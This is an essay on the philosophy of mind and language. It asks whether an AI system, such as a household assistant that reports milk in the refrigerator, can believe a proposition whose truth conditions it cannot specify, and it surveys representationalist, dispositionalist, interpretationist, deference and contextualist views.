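# Whether an AI system can believe a proposition whose truth conditions it cannot specify

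## What does it mean to believe a proposition and to specify its truth conditions?

Belief is the attitude a person has when they regard something as true, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define it in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Their examples include the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. In philosophy, the word does not imply faith, doubt or long reflection. People believe that they have heads, though hardly anyone thinks about it.

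To believe a proposition is to hold it true, and philosophers commonly identify a proposition by its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. Whether AI systems have beliefs at all is disputed. Even if they do, it is unclear whether a system believes anything definite when it cannot say what those circumstances are. One can raise the same doubt about animals, which cannot speak, and about people, who often struggle to explain exactly what they mean.

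Suppose a household AI assistant has a camera in the refrigerator, a file of notes and an account with a grocer. In the morning it reports "There is milk in the refrigerator" and writes the same sentence in its notes, and that afternoon it leaves milk off the grocery order. The family would say that the assistant believes there is milk in the refrigerator. This is a belief attribution, a claim that a particular system believes a particular proposition. Whether the attribution is correct depends on what propositions are and what it takes to believe one.

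### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what someone believes or says, and what can be true or false. It is distinct from any sentence, since "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains. Philosophers also want propositions to serve as the meanings of sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) quotes David Lewis's suspicion that the notion is "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata". These conflicts matter little for an everyday remark, such as one about milk.

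A propositional attitude is a mental state of taking some stance towards a proposition, such as believing, doubting, hoping for or intending it. The stance matters as much as the proposition. An assistant that believes there is milk in the refrigerator won't order any, while one with the unmet goal of having milk in the refrigerator will. Chalmers (2025) gives a higher-stakes example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one whose goal is war.

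Beliefs can also be occurrent or dispositional. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought seldom crosses his mind. When it does, he has the belief occurrently. The rest of the time he has it dispositionally, ready to come to mind when he sees a plaid tie.

Truth conditions are the circumstances in which a sentence, thought or belief would be true. Knowing them is different from knowing whether it is true. Most people understand what it would take for rain to have fallen on their street exactly a thousand years ago, but nobody knows whether it did. Philosophers dispute how far truth conditions determine which proposition is believed. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) in which the belief is true, so specifying the truth conditions determines the proposition.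 But 1 + 1 = 2 and cos 0 = 1 are both true in every possible world, so on this view they are the same proposition, and a child who believes the first also believes the second. Stalnaker replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, such as the belief that a certain formula expresses a truth, but few philosophers have followed him. The main alternative treats propositions as structures made of concepts, as sentences are made of words, which allows the two to be different propositions.

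The disagreement hardly matters for the milk report. On both views, beliefs that would be true in different circumstances are different beliefs, and a state with no settled truth conditions would seem to leave no settled proposition for the system to believe.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" coming next and a low one to "banana". The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and reworks these lists through many layers of calculation. The temporary numbers produced during the calculation are the model's activations. The weights are the lasting numbers that determine how the calculation runs. Developers set them by having the model predict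 vast amounts of existing text and adjusting the weights slightly each time. Further training, often on people's ratings of the model's answers, makes it conversational. After that, the weights normally stay fixed during use, and the prompt supplies the context, which consists of the user's question, the conversation so far, and any notes or camera descriptions that the surrounding software adds.

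In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use "language agent" to mean a language model with memory and planning built around it. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant keeps a stream of observations in English, and the model selects the relevant ones and uses them to draft a plan for the day. One inhabitant, whose starting description included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and asked what they would like to do there. The household assistant works in a similar way.

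Chalmers places a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. This fits a belief that a model may pick up in training, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, but not a belief about this week's milk, which arrived after training ended. If the assistant has a standing belief about the milk between prompts, the note in its file must be part of that belief.

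### Three accounts of belief

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents remains controversial. Most of the discussion centers on three accounts of belief.

According to representationalism, having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept something like this view. Jerry Fodor thought of these states as sentences in an inner language, while other representationalists think they are more like maps. Storing a representation is not enough, because it must also be available for drawing inferences and choosing means to ends. So a representationalist will ask whether some state of the assistant represents that there is milk in the refrigerator, and whether that state causes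 the assistant to leave milk off the order.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents pass this test easily because their notes are English sentences, which can be true or false, and the notes guide what the agents do. But although an English reader can evaluate a note, showing that it has the same content for the agent takes a further argument. Herrmann and Levinstein look instead for a mark of truth inside the model. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use of any candidate, where "use" means that the model draws on the mark to determine its output.

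Representationalists must also account for beliefs that are not stored individually. A person who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Representationalists usually count these as implicit beliefs, which follow quickly from something stored. The assistant's file may contain no sentence about whether the refrigerator is empty. But if it contains the milk sentence, and it follows at once that the refrigerator is not empty, we have about as much reason to attribute that belief to the assistant as the one about milk.

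For a dispositionalist, to believe that there is milk is to be disposed to act as though there is, such as by saying so when asked, relying on it when making plans, and showing surprise at an empty shelf. Internal structure matters only insofar as it produces these dispositions. The Stanford entry on belief gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody has any idea what is in his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

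Roderick Chisholm objected that no single belief produces a particular behaviour by itself. People who expect rain carry umbrellas only if they want to stay dry and think umbrellas help. Most dispositionalists now accept this and refer to other beliefs and desires when they describe the dispositions involved in a belief. Some, including Eric Schwitzgebel, add dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise as well as showing it. On his version, an assistant with the right behaviour and inferences but no experience would be a borderline case of a believer. Without that addition, the assistant would still need a broad and fairly steady pattern of conduct, which it may lack. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) say that a model's answers can shift with small changes in wording, and that this is perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that it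 has beliefs.

Interpretationism holds that a system has the beliefs that best explain and predict its behaviour as that of a rational agent. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender along with Donald Davidson, points out that one can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires on which it would be rational for it to act. Attributing beliefs is justified where the other methods become unmanageable. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains all these actions together, which no description of her muscles could do. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing, because its design already predicts its behaviour well enough. On this view, whether the assistant believes there is milk depends on whether attributing that belief predicts its reports, orders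 and recipe suggestions more simply than an account of its software does.

The account of belief one holds affects what an experiment can establish. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models (2026)* examines whether belief attributions predict what models do in single-shot decision problems. It concludes that these attributions can be a useful abstraction, but grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A representationalist can easily take this sceptical position, but an interpretationist would find it much harder to defend, at least if the predictions keep succeeding outside single-shot decisions.

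Chalmers suggests avoiding part of this dispute by speaking of a system's "models" and "goals", which need not be mental states. He is willing to say that even a thermostat represents the temperature as being 60 degrees. This may spare researchers an argument about minds, but the problem of content remains, because a model of a kitchen, like a belief about it, has to represent the kitchen as being a particular way.

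### Three grades of specification

None of these accounts, as stated, includes an ability to say when one's belief would be true. To specify truth conditions is to do just that, informatively and without merely repeating the sentence. Repetition is nonetheless worth setting out as a lowest grade, because it looks so much like the real thing. The logician Alfred Tarski, in *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), asked under what conditions "snow is white" is true, and arrived at this:

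"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Tarski was after a test for definitions of truth: an adequate definition must yield every statement of this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* gives the general form as

\[ \phi(s) \text{ if and only if } \psi \]

where *s* names a sentence, φ stands for "is true", and ψ is a copy of that sentence in the language of the definition. Copying is all the task requires. A one-line program can put any string in quotation marks, add "is true if and only if", and print the string again, and it will do this for "the borogoves are mimsy" as readily as for snow.

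Changing the right-hand side does not by itself produce a better specification, because a specification must also be correct about circumstances that do not obtain. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" happens to hold, since snow is white and grass is green, but anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that "Snow is white" is false in a world with white snow and brown grass.

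An informative paraphrase meets that demand at least roughly. For example, the milk report is true if the household's cooling appliance contains some of the white liquid that cows produce and people drink. Someone who didn't know the word "refrigerator" would learn something from this. Chatbots can often produce such paraphrases on request, so an assistant that could say nothing about the truth conditions of its own report would be unusual.

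A system's paraphrase of a proposition may not show that the system understands it. A model trained on many dictionaries and explanations might assemble a paraphrase from those, and sceptics infer that it is only predicting sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what training rewards does not settle how the system achieves it. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth about some things. The reply defeats the sceptics' inference, but it does not show that any particular paraphrase comes from understanding. Someone can also grasp truth conditions, in the sense of understanding them, without being able to put them into words. For example, a toddler who fetches the milk when asked and complains when it has run out may grasp the truth conditions of a sentence about milk without being able to paraphrase it.

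The highest grade of specification would be a complete list of the circumstances that would make the sentence true. If Stalnaker is right, a set of such circumstances exists, but that doesn't mean anyone can list them. A short rule can sometimes replace even an infinite list, as "it divides by two without remainder" does for the even numbers. It is less clear that any rule could settle every case of milk in a refrigerator without relying on the judgment of whoever applies it. Contextualists, who hold that what a sentence says depends on the occasion of use far beyond words such as "I" and "here", think no rule could. On their view, the milk sentence can be true on one occasion and false on another even if nothing in the refrigerator has changed. If they are right, the assistant's owners could not supply the list either.

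### Three ways in which specification can fail

Content may be impossible to specify because the system cannot state it, because observers cannot, or because it is not definite enough for anyone to state. These cases call for different responses, and an argument that switches between them proves nothing.

Suppose the family's previous refrigerator had a weight sensor under the milk shelf and a controller that ordered milk whenever the shelf became too light. The controller had no language, so it could not specify the truth conditions of its signal, but an engineer could, by giving the weight at which the signal was correct. In this case, the controller's inability to specify truth conditions is no evidence that its state lacked them, whether or not that state should be called a belief.

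Observers may be unable to specify a belief's truth conditions because they lack the language to do so. Chalmers warns that a system may have attitudes to propositions that neither its own language nor ours can express, and that researchers might need new notation to capture them even imperfectly. For example, the assistant's activations might track some combination of door openings, temperature and time of day that corresponds to no human concept. Such a state could be definitely right or definitely wrong about the kitchen even if researchers had no sentence that expressed its content.

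The standard example of indefinite content is a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" well before she understands what doctors are. Stalnaker, who takes the case from Dennett, says that at some stage she "half" believes it. She can rule out some, but not all, of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor. She may know that he does not drive a bus but be unable to distinguish a doctor from a pharmacist. There may then be no answer to whether she believes that he is a doctor or only that he works with sick people, even given a full record of her brain.

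A researcher who tries and fails to write down what an AI system believes may lack the words for the belief's content, or there may be no content to describe. Better concepts or instruments would eventually help only in the first case. Until they exist, a failed search is weak evidence for either explanation.

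## Must a believer grasp the truth conditions of what it believes?

The child who says "Daddy is a doctor" before she understands what doctors are certainly sounds like a believer. She will contradict anyone who calls her father a farmer. Yet a simple argument implies that she does not believe he is a doctor, because she does not know what it would take for that to be true:

1. Nobody can believe a proposition without understanding it.
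2. To understand a proposition is to know its truth conditions.
3. Therefore, nobody can believe a proposition without knowing its truth conditions.

The conclusion follows, and both premises are attractive. It seems odd that someone could hold a thing true with no idea what it was. And understanding "The bridge is closed" seems to involve little more than knowing how things would have to be with the bridge for the sentence to be true. But "knowing" can mean several things here. A person who knows some truth conditions might be able to state them, or to recognise when they hold, or only to draw sensible conclusions from supposing that they hold. The argument excludes almost everybody or almost nobody, depending on which of these abilities belief requires.

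The German logician Gottlob Frege supplied versions of both premises. In *The Thought* (1918) he distinguished grasping a thought, which is roughly what philosophers now call a proposition, from judging that it is true. Judging a thought requires grasping it, but someone can grasp a thought without judging it, as when asking whether a bridge is closed. In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege specified the conditions under which each sentence of his logical notation would be true, and said that each sentence expresses the thought that its conditions hold. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that to understand a proposition is "to know what is the case if it is true".

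Donald Davidson built a theory of meaning on the same idea. *Truth and Meaning* (1967) proposed using statements of Tarski's pattern, such as the one about snow, to give the meanings of sentences. A finite set of rules about words and how they combine would yield one such statement for every sentence of a language. Someone who knew the rules could interpret the language's speakers. Davidson did not claim that the speakers themselves know them, so his theory gives less support than one might expect to the premise that understanding is knowledge of truth conditions. He instead required believers to have related beliefs. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) he argued that anyone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must have many other beliefs about guns, such as that they are weapons and that they last for some time. No single one of these beliefs is compulsory, but a person with none of them would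 not be thinking about guns.

### Why knowing cannot always be stating

In *What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)* (1976), the philosopher Michael Dummett asked what form a speaker's knowledge of truth conditions could take. His answer rules out the strictest reading of the requirement that believers grasp the truth conditions of what they believe, which is that they must be able to state them.

Understanding a sentence cannot always consist in being able to state when it would be true. A pupil can learn what "17 is prime" means from the explanation that 17 is greater than 1 and that no whole numbers divide it except 1 and itself, but only because she already understands "divide" and "whole number". If her understanding of those words also consisted in being able to explain them, she would need to understand the further words she used to do so. Her explanations would either never end or return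 to the words she had set out to explain. Similarly, an English speaker could learn German entirely from statements in English, but that would leave her understanding of English unexplained.

So some understanding has to consist in something other than the ability to make statements. Dummett called it implicit knowledge, and he insisted that it must show itself in the way people use language. Otherwise one could credit anybody with it, or nobody, and no observation would count either way. The toddler who fetches the milk displays knowledge of this kind. (Dummett's regress concerns the understanding that a speaker brings to a statement of truth conditions. The contextualist regress is a separate argument, about whether any such statement is complete.)

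Dummett's demand that understanding be shown in use makes some sentences hard to account for. Nobody can now check whether rain fell on a person's street a thousand years ago, so it is unclear what she could do to show that she knows what would make that true. *Truth* (1959), an earlier paper of Dummett's, uses the example "Jones was brave", said of a dead man who never faced danger. Dummett came to think that understanding such sentences could not mean knowing conditions that might hold without anyone being able to tell. He suggested explaining understanding instead as the ability to recognise what would establish a sentence. On that view, understanding is knowledge of truth conditions only if nothing can be true that we could not possibly find out.

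One reply is that people show their understanding of the sentence about rain piece by piece. They can recognise rain when it falls, find the street, and put events in order of time. Dummett thought this begged the question, because it assumes that abilities people use on cases they can check amount to an understanding of cases they can't. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but neither side holds that a person must be able to put the truth conditions into words.

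### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans gave a more exact account of what it is to understand a thought piece by piece. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which appeared after his death, he proposed what he called the generality constraint. Let *a* and *b* be things that a person can think about, and let *F* and *G* be properties of which she has a conception. Then:

\[ \text{if she can think } Fa \text{ and } Gb, \text{ she can also think } Ga \text{ and } Fb \]

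Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Boris is hungry must be able to think that Anna is hungry and that Boris is tall. She need not believe either of these things or have ever considered them. But suppose she said "Anna is tall" whenever Anna stood against the door frame, and could not understand the idea that Anna was hungry, though she understood hunger in other people. Then she would have learned a response to Anna at the door frame, but would not yet have a concept of Anna. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the idea that the number seven is hungry.

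This form of grasp is demanding, since it extends to every property of which the thinker has a conception, but it doesn't require her to state anything. A person can come close to achieving it while understanding very little. The girl may be able to think that her aunt is a doctor too, that her teacher is not one, or that some doctors are tall, and still be unable to tell a doctor from a pharmacist. She can use the concept in new combinations without applying it to the right people. For thoughts about particular objects, Evans therefore added a condition that he took from Bertrand Russell. The thinker must know which object the thought is about, meaning that she can distinguish it from all others. An equally strict condition on thoughts about kinds of thing would disqualify a great many adults.

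### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of an elm was no different from his idea of a beech. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms. If he had pointed at a beech and said "That is an elm", he would have been wrong, although nothing he knew about elms counted against it. He attributed this to a division of labor among speakers, in which most people can use a word because a few can tell what it applies to. How much each speaker must know varies with the word. *Deferential Concepts* (Recanati, 2000) quotes Putnam's observation that English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches.

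The case shows that what a person says can have definite truth conditions even when nothing that person knows settles them. But this is a point about words, so one could accept it and still think that Putnam's beliefs about elms were vaguer than his sentences.

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge argued that the same is true of beliefs. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, for instance that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. The man feels a pain in his thigh and tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread there. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Most people would say that, before the visit, he believed he had arthritis in his thigh. But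 he cannot have fully grasped what it takes to have arthritis, or he would have known that it can't occur in the thigh.

Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body, history and pains, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints, including the one in his thigh. His word does not mean arthritis there, and what he tells his doctor is true. Burge concluded that what the man believes depends partly on how other people use his words. The argument relies heavily on how we ordinarily report beliefs, and a defender of the grasp requirement may answer that we report them carelessly. Still, the man himself will probably describe his mistake by saying that he used to think he had arthritis in his thigh, and it would be strange for him to say that he had only been wrong about a word.

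Even people who use a word competently can be ignorant in this way. Recanati takes from Keith Donnellan a contrast between elms and water. Everyone can tell water from gin or olive oil. But on Twin Earth, Putnam's imaginary planet where a different substance called XYZ fills the lakes and quenches thirst, the same people might well mistake XYZ for water and need a chemist to correct them. So a person can have the ordinary concept of water and identify samples of it every day without knowing what would count as water in all possible circumstances. If belief required that further knowledge, nobody before modern chemistry could have believed that there was water in a well.

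### Do such people believe something about a word?

Defenders of the requirement can reply that the people in these cases do grasp what they believe, because what they believe is more modest than what they say. Recanati gives a more extreme version of Burge's example, in which a woman with no idea what arthritis is hears from her doctor that she has it and tells her husband "I have arthritis". Donnellan suggests that she has come to believe only that she has some ailment called "arthritis". She knows what would make that true. On this view, her sentence and her belief have different truth conditions, and she fails to understand only the sentence.

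Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, treat some uses of names in a similar way. Someone at a university overhears a prestigious professor say that Molly Malone is extremely brilliant. The hearer has no idea who Molly Malone is but trusts the professor, and so repeats the sentence. Let *F* stand for being a woman called "Molly Malone" and *G* for being extremely brilliant. What the hearer believes is then

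\[ \exists x\,[Fx \land Gx \land \forall y\,(Fy \rightarrow y = x)] \]

or, in words, that exactly one woman has that name and that she is extremely brilliant. A friend of Molly Malone's who utters the same sentence believes something about a particular person. If he takes the hearer to share his belief, Moya and Grimaltos say, he is mistaken.

This is most convincing when the person knows least. Someone who has only just heard a stranger's name can do little with it except wonder who she is. Burge's original patient knows much more. He has had arthritis for years, and when he fears that it is getting worse, he is afraid for his joints.

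The reply also changes the truth conditions of the belief. If doctors had used "arthritis" as their word for migraine, and the woman had migraines and healthy joints, it would be true that she had an ailment called "arthritis" and false that she had arthritis. Recanati argues similarly that because people call beeches "elms" in some possible worlds, a concept that means "the tree called an elm" is not really a concept of elms.

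The reply would have awkward results if it were extended to everything people believe on someone else's word. An English patient and a French patient with the same diagnosis would believe different things, one about the word "arthritis" and the other about the word "arthrite". Yet Moya and Grimaltos themselves start from the observation that speakers of different languages can believe the same thing, for example that it is raining. This does not prove that Recanati's patient believes she has arthritis, but defending the requirement this way means holding that many beliefs which seem to be about diseases, metals or trees are at least partly about words.

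### Half-understood beliefs

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that people can believe what they do not fully understand, but with a special attitude. In *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, Sperber (1997) starts from the idea that the mind stores some representations as plain facts and uses them freely as premises. He calls these beliefs intuitive. For example, you see leaves under a bare tree and, without any deliberate reasoning, believe that the tree has lost its leaves. A reflective belief is embedded in another representation that gives a reason to accept it, such as "It is a scientific fact that..." or "My teacher, who knows about these things, says that...". The person treats the whole representation as plain fact and accepts the embedded part because of the rest.

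People fully understand many of their reflective beliefs. Someone who has worked out on paper that the prime factors of 9139 are 13, 19 and 37 believes it because of the calculation, and understands it. The difficult cases are those in which someone believes a claim on the authority of its source but understands only part of it. Sperber imagines a girl called Lisa whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then, Lisa had taken "Sun" to be the name of a single object. She can believe intuitively that there are millions of things like the Sun, and that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. She cannot believe the teacher's own claim intuitively, because she lacks the concept needed to represent it. But she will repeat the claim, agree with others who make it, and draw some conclusions from it. By everyday standards she believes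 that there are millions of suns, and Sperber sees no reason to overrule those standards.

He has a general argument that such beliefs are possible. People have a limited stock of concepts at any given time, but they can quote words for which they have no concept yet, and can have good reason to think the quoted sentence is true. So they can accept in quotation some things that they could not accept directly. Keeping half-understood sentences in quotation is also a sensible precaution, because if people stored them as facts and reasoned from them without restraint, contradictions could arise unnoticed.

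*Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* (Sperber 2010) describes a child whose teacher tells her that there are negative numbers. She learns to write them with a minus sign and do arithmetic with them, but they don't seem to fit with what she took numbers to be. She accepts them on the teacher's authority. Sperber calls the content of her belief "semi-propositional", meaning that she has only half understood it and has limited commitments about what it presupposes and entails. After enough exercises, she may understand negative numbers well enough for all practical purposes and treat their existence as a plain fact.

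In a comment on the same post, Sperber connected this distinction with truth conditions. On his account, someone whose belief is propositional knows what would make it true or false or, equivalently, what it entails, so far as that is relevant to her. Someone whose belief is semi-propositional lacks this knowledge. Sperber thus rejects the conclusion of the argument from Frege and Wittgenstein but keeps the weaker claim that nobody can believe a proposition *intuitively* without knowing its truth conditions. But it is doubtful that his two tests are equivalent. Putnam knew that elms are trees, lose their leaves in autumn and can burn. He could draw most of the conclusions that mattered to him, and still could not have said what would make "That is an elm" true and "That is a beech" false.

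Sperber argues that requiring people to properly understand whatever they believe would create problems and bring no clear benefit. Anthropologists and historians of ideas would have to stop calling a great many of the beliefs they study "beliefs". By definition, nobody could believe in the Trinity, because Christians regard it as a mystery beyond human understanding. He adds that his point does not depend on the word "belief", since people would still hold things true in two different ways, whatever those ways were called.

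The anthropologist Maurice Bloch doubts that half-understood beliefs are special. Commenting on Sperber's 2010 post, he described putting compost on his garden without a second thought. If his cabbages failed, he would realise that he could not fully explain how compost helps them, and he would soon lose track of a biochemist's explanation. He thinks someone who pours rum on the ground to please the ancestors, then falls ill and begins to ask questions, is in much the same position. In Bloch's opinion, people always live in a "semi-propositional world". Sperber replied that ordinary people use the word "know" sensibly, for instance in deciding whom to trust, even though philosophers have long failed to agree on a definition. By that standard, Bloch understands the claim about compost quite well, since he knows what to expect of his cabbages if it is true.

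Half-understanding may come in more than one form. The child who hears about negative numbers expects that an explanation exists and that work will bring her closer to it. Gergely says in *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice* that believers in the Trinity may have no such expectation, and may even be wary of trying to clarify the doctrine, because its obscurity is part of what they share with other believers. He also pointed out that young children are bad at remembering where they learned things, which seems to be a problem for an account based on trust in a source. Sperber replied that the believer need not remember the source, so long as she still thinks it was reliable. He added that such beliefs stay reflective because someone who tries to reason from a half-understood sentence is likely to get stuck, since she does not know some of its more direct consequences.

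### Recanati's objections

Recanati agrees with Sperber that people believe things they only partly understand. Unlike Sperber, he holds that what these people believe is as definite as what experts believe, and that they believe it in the ordinary way.

His case for definite content relies on a distinction between the content of an expression and its character, which is the rule that takes us from a context to a content. The character of "I" is that it picks out whoever is speaking. When the doctor says "You have arthritis" and the patient says "I have arthritis", the words "you" and "I" follow different rules and pick out the same woman. Recanati thinks that the word "arthritis" works similarly. The doctor has the ordinary concept of arthritis. The patient has a deferential concept, which Recanati writes as R_doctor(arthritis). In general,

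\[ R_x(s) \text{ has, in a given context, whatever content } s \text{ has for the person } x \]

where *s* is a word and *x* is the person on whose understanding the thinker relies. The woman thinks of her disease as what the doctor calls "arthritis", but this description belongs to the rule by which her thought reaches the disease. Her thought is about arthritis, just as a thought with "I" in it is about a person and not about a pronoun. Deference can also lead away from the usual meaning. In *Ascriptions with an Attitude*, a thesis at the University of Granada, Villanueva Fernández gives the example of a traveller called Antonio who always confuses Bahrain with Qatar. A friend who adopts Antonio's usage and thinks that he is not yet back from "Bahrain" has a thought about Qatar.

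The objection about attitude depends on Recanati's definition of belief, which Villanueva Fernández quotes. On this definition, to believe that *p* is to accept a representation which means that *p*. The patient accepts a representation which, thanks to the doctor, means that she has arthritis, so she believes that she has arthritis in the same sense as the doctor does. Sperber had warned that it is risky to reason freely from sentences one does not understand. Recanati replies that people do not generally know the contents of the representations they accept, so deferential beliefs are ordinary. Anyone who thinks about water without knowing any chemistry is in a similar position.

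The objection about content seems right for Lisa and for the child who learns of negative numbers. Their teachers' words have definite meanings, and the children intend to agree with their teachers. That someone only half understands a message doesn't show that its content is only partly definite. The objection about attitude is weaker. A pupil might learn from her teacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches without knowing what a synecdoche is (a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, or the whole for a part). She could not find one on the page or say whether the remark is praise or criticism. By contrast, someone who knows no chemistry can wash in water, cook with it and warn children away from it. Recanati may be right that both have beliefs with definite contents, but they still differ in what they can do with those beliefs, and Sperber set out to describe that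 difference. Whether it makes for two kinds of belief, or for one kind that people can use to varying degrees, is partly a matter of classification.

The philosopher Woodfield, to whom Recanati was replying, objected that people come to understand a word gradually, whereas an invisible pair of quotation marks is either there or not. Recanati agreed and changed his account. He now says that a new word serves as a deferential concept from the moment a person acquires it, and that it gradually merges with other concepts, such as the ability to recognise the thing by sight. He admits that he does not know how to describe the merging.

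Deference also has to end somewhere. If every speaker used "elm" in reliance on some other speaker, Recanati argues, the word would not denote any particular tree. Villanueva Fernández discusses followers of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who accept his statement that the unconscious is structured like a language but cannot say in full what it means. Sperber and Recanati both think that Lacan's own understanding of the sentence was not enough to give it a definite content. If so, his followers' belief has no definite content either. The arthritis patient also cannot state the truth conditions of her belief, but her doctor can.

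### How much grasp belief requires

Dummett's regress rules out requiring believers to be able to state the truth conditions of what they believe. Even a fluent and thoughtful speaker could not state the truth conditions of every sentence she understands.

If believers had to be able to recognise instances of what their beliefs are about, Putnam, who could not tell elms from beeches, would have no beliefs about elms, and nobody would have beliefs about the weather a thousand years ago. It is more plausible to require this ability of a community, so that people who cannot tell elms from beeches can have beliefs about elms only if somebody else can tell them apart. For a word such as "negative", the corresponding ability would be calculating correctly. Having the ability is good evidence that an individual understands the word, and often better evidence than giving a definition, since people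 can recite a definition and still misapply the word.

It is harder to see how someone could believe a proposition without being able to draw any inferences from it. The inferences need not all be correct. Burge's patient wrongly inferred arthritis from a pain in his thigh, but he also drew many correct conclusions about his joints, his pain and his prospects. Sperber contrasts Lisa, who draws at least a few conclusions from what her teacher said, with someone who repeats a Latin formula without understanding a word of it. If a person could infer nothing from a sentence and would never act differently because of it, representationalists, dispositionalists and interpretationists would all have little reason to say that she believed what it expresses. Belief probably requires no exact number of inferences. As the girl who says that her father is a doctor learns more, it will become steadily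 less misleading to say that she believes it.

Deference can settle which proposition a person believes when her own inferences leave it open. Putnam's conclusions about elms would have applied equally well to beeches, and other people's use of the word "elm" made his belief a belief about elms. Even here the believer needs some understanding. Recanati holds that nobody can think with a symbol that has no interpretation for them, so the patient must at least take "arthritis" to mean whatever her doctor means by it. She must also rely on someone who has the concept, or who relies in turn on someone else who has it. Whether a language model can defer to people in this way is a further question. Human believers must still be able to reason and act on a proposition to some extent, and either their own abilities or those of the people they rely on must determine which proposition it is.

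## Does context-dependence start a regress that no specification can end?

The arthritis patient relies on her doctor to know what would make her belief true. Contextualists argue that nobody, including the doctor, could state those conditions completely, because what a sentence is used to say depends on the occasion.

Everyone accepts that a few words, such as "I", are context-dependent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* explains that standard theories of meaning handle these words by pairing the sentence with a short list of facts, such as who is speaking. Contextualists rely on harder cases, in which the truth conditions vary even when everybody knows who is speaking, where and when.

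### Grass, cats, milk and a squash ball

John Searle's *The Background of Meaning* (1980) compares "Bill cut the grass" with "Sally cut the cake". Stabbing the grass with a knife would not obey an order to cut it, and neither would running over a cake with a lawnmower. Yet Searle denied that "cut" is ambiguous. One test for ambiguity is to apply a word to two things at once. "He lost his keys and his temper" sounds like a joke because "lost" changes its sense halfway through. Beyer, in *Meaning, Context, and Background*, finds nothing wrong with "Bill opened the hand and the door", though the two actions are quite different. What counts as cutting the grass can also vary. On a farm that sells strips of turf, it would mean slicing the grass.

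In an earlier paper, *Literal meaning* (1978), Searle imagined a cat and a mat touching in outer space, with no gravity to make either of them the upper one. It is hard to say whether the cat is on the mat. Adding "and there is gravity" to the truth conditions would not fix this, because the sentence can be true without gravity. Searle imagined travellers who watch pairs of cats and mats drift past their spaceship window, some with the cat uppermost from where the travellers sit and some with the mat uppermost. If one traveller asks which it is this time, "The cat is on the mat" is a perfectly good answer and can be true.

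*The molecular meaning of milk* (Sæbø 2010) sets out two versions of an example that Charles Travis published in *The Uses of Sense* (1989). A refrigerator contains no milk except a puddle at the bottom. In one version, somebody wants milk for coffee and a speaker tells them, "There's milk in the refrigerator". In the other, somebody has just cleaned the refrigerator, and the speaker looks inside and exclaims the same words. Most people would call the remark false in the coffee version and true in the cleaning version, although the puddle and the meanings of the words are the same in both.

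*Meaning's Role in Truth* (Travis 1996) adds the case of a squash ball. Jones wants to know what shape squash balls take when they rebound. She watches Pia hit one and says "The ball is round" just as it flattens into an egg shape, so she is wrong. Fiona, who has never seen squash and can see only a blur, asks what shape the ball is. Alf replies "The ball is round", and he is right, since that is the sort of ball it is. Travis argues that there are several reasonable views of what it takes for a ball to be round, and that the circumstances in which someone speaks, rather than the meaning of "round", determine which one applies.

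Sæbø considers the reply that the speaker in the coffee version says something true but misleading, and compares the warning "There is a bull in the field", said of a bull too gentle to hurt anyone. People readily call that warning true but misleading, whereas they call the remark about milk false. Sæbø prefers to say that "milk" may contain a hidden variable whose value the context supplies, such as "milk suitable for coffee". This keeps the theory of meaning orderly, but working out the value requires open-ended reasoning about what the speaker could sensibly mean. Sæbø admits that a semanticist who uses a letter for the variable may know she will never spell that reasoning out.

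### Three rounds with the milk sentence

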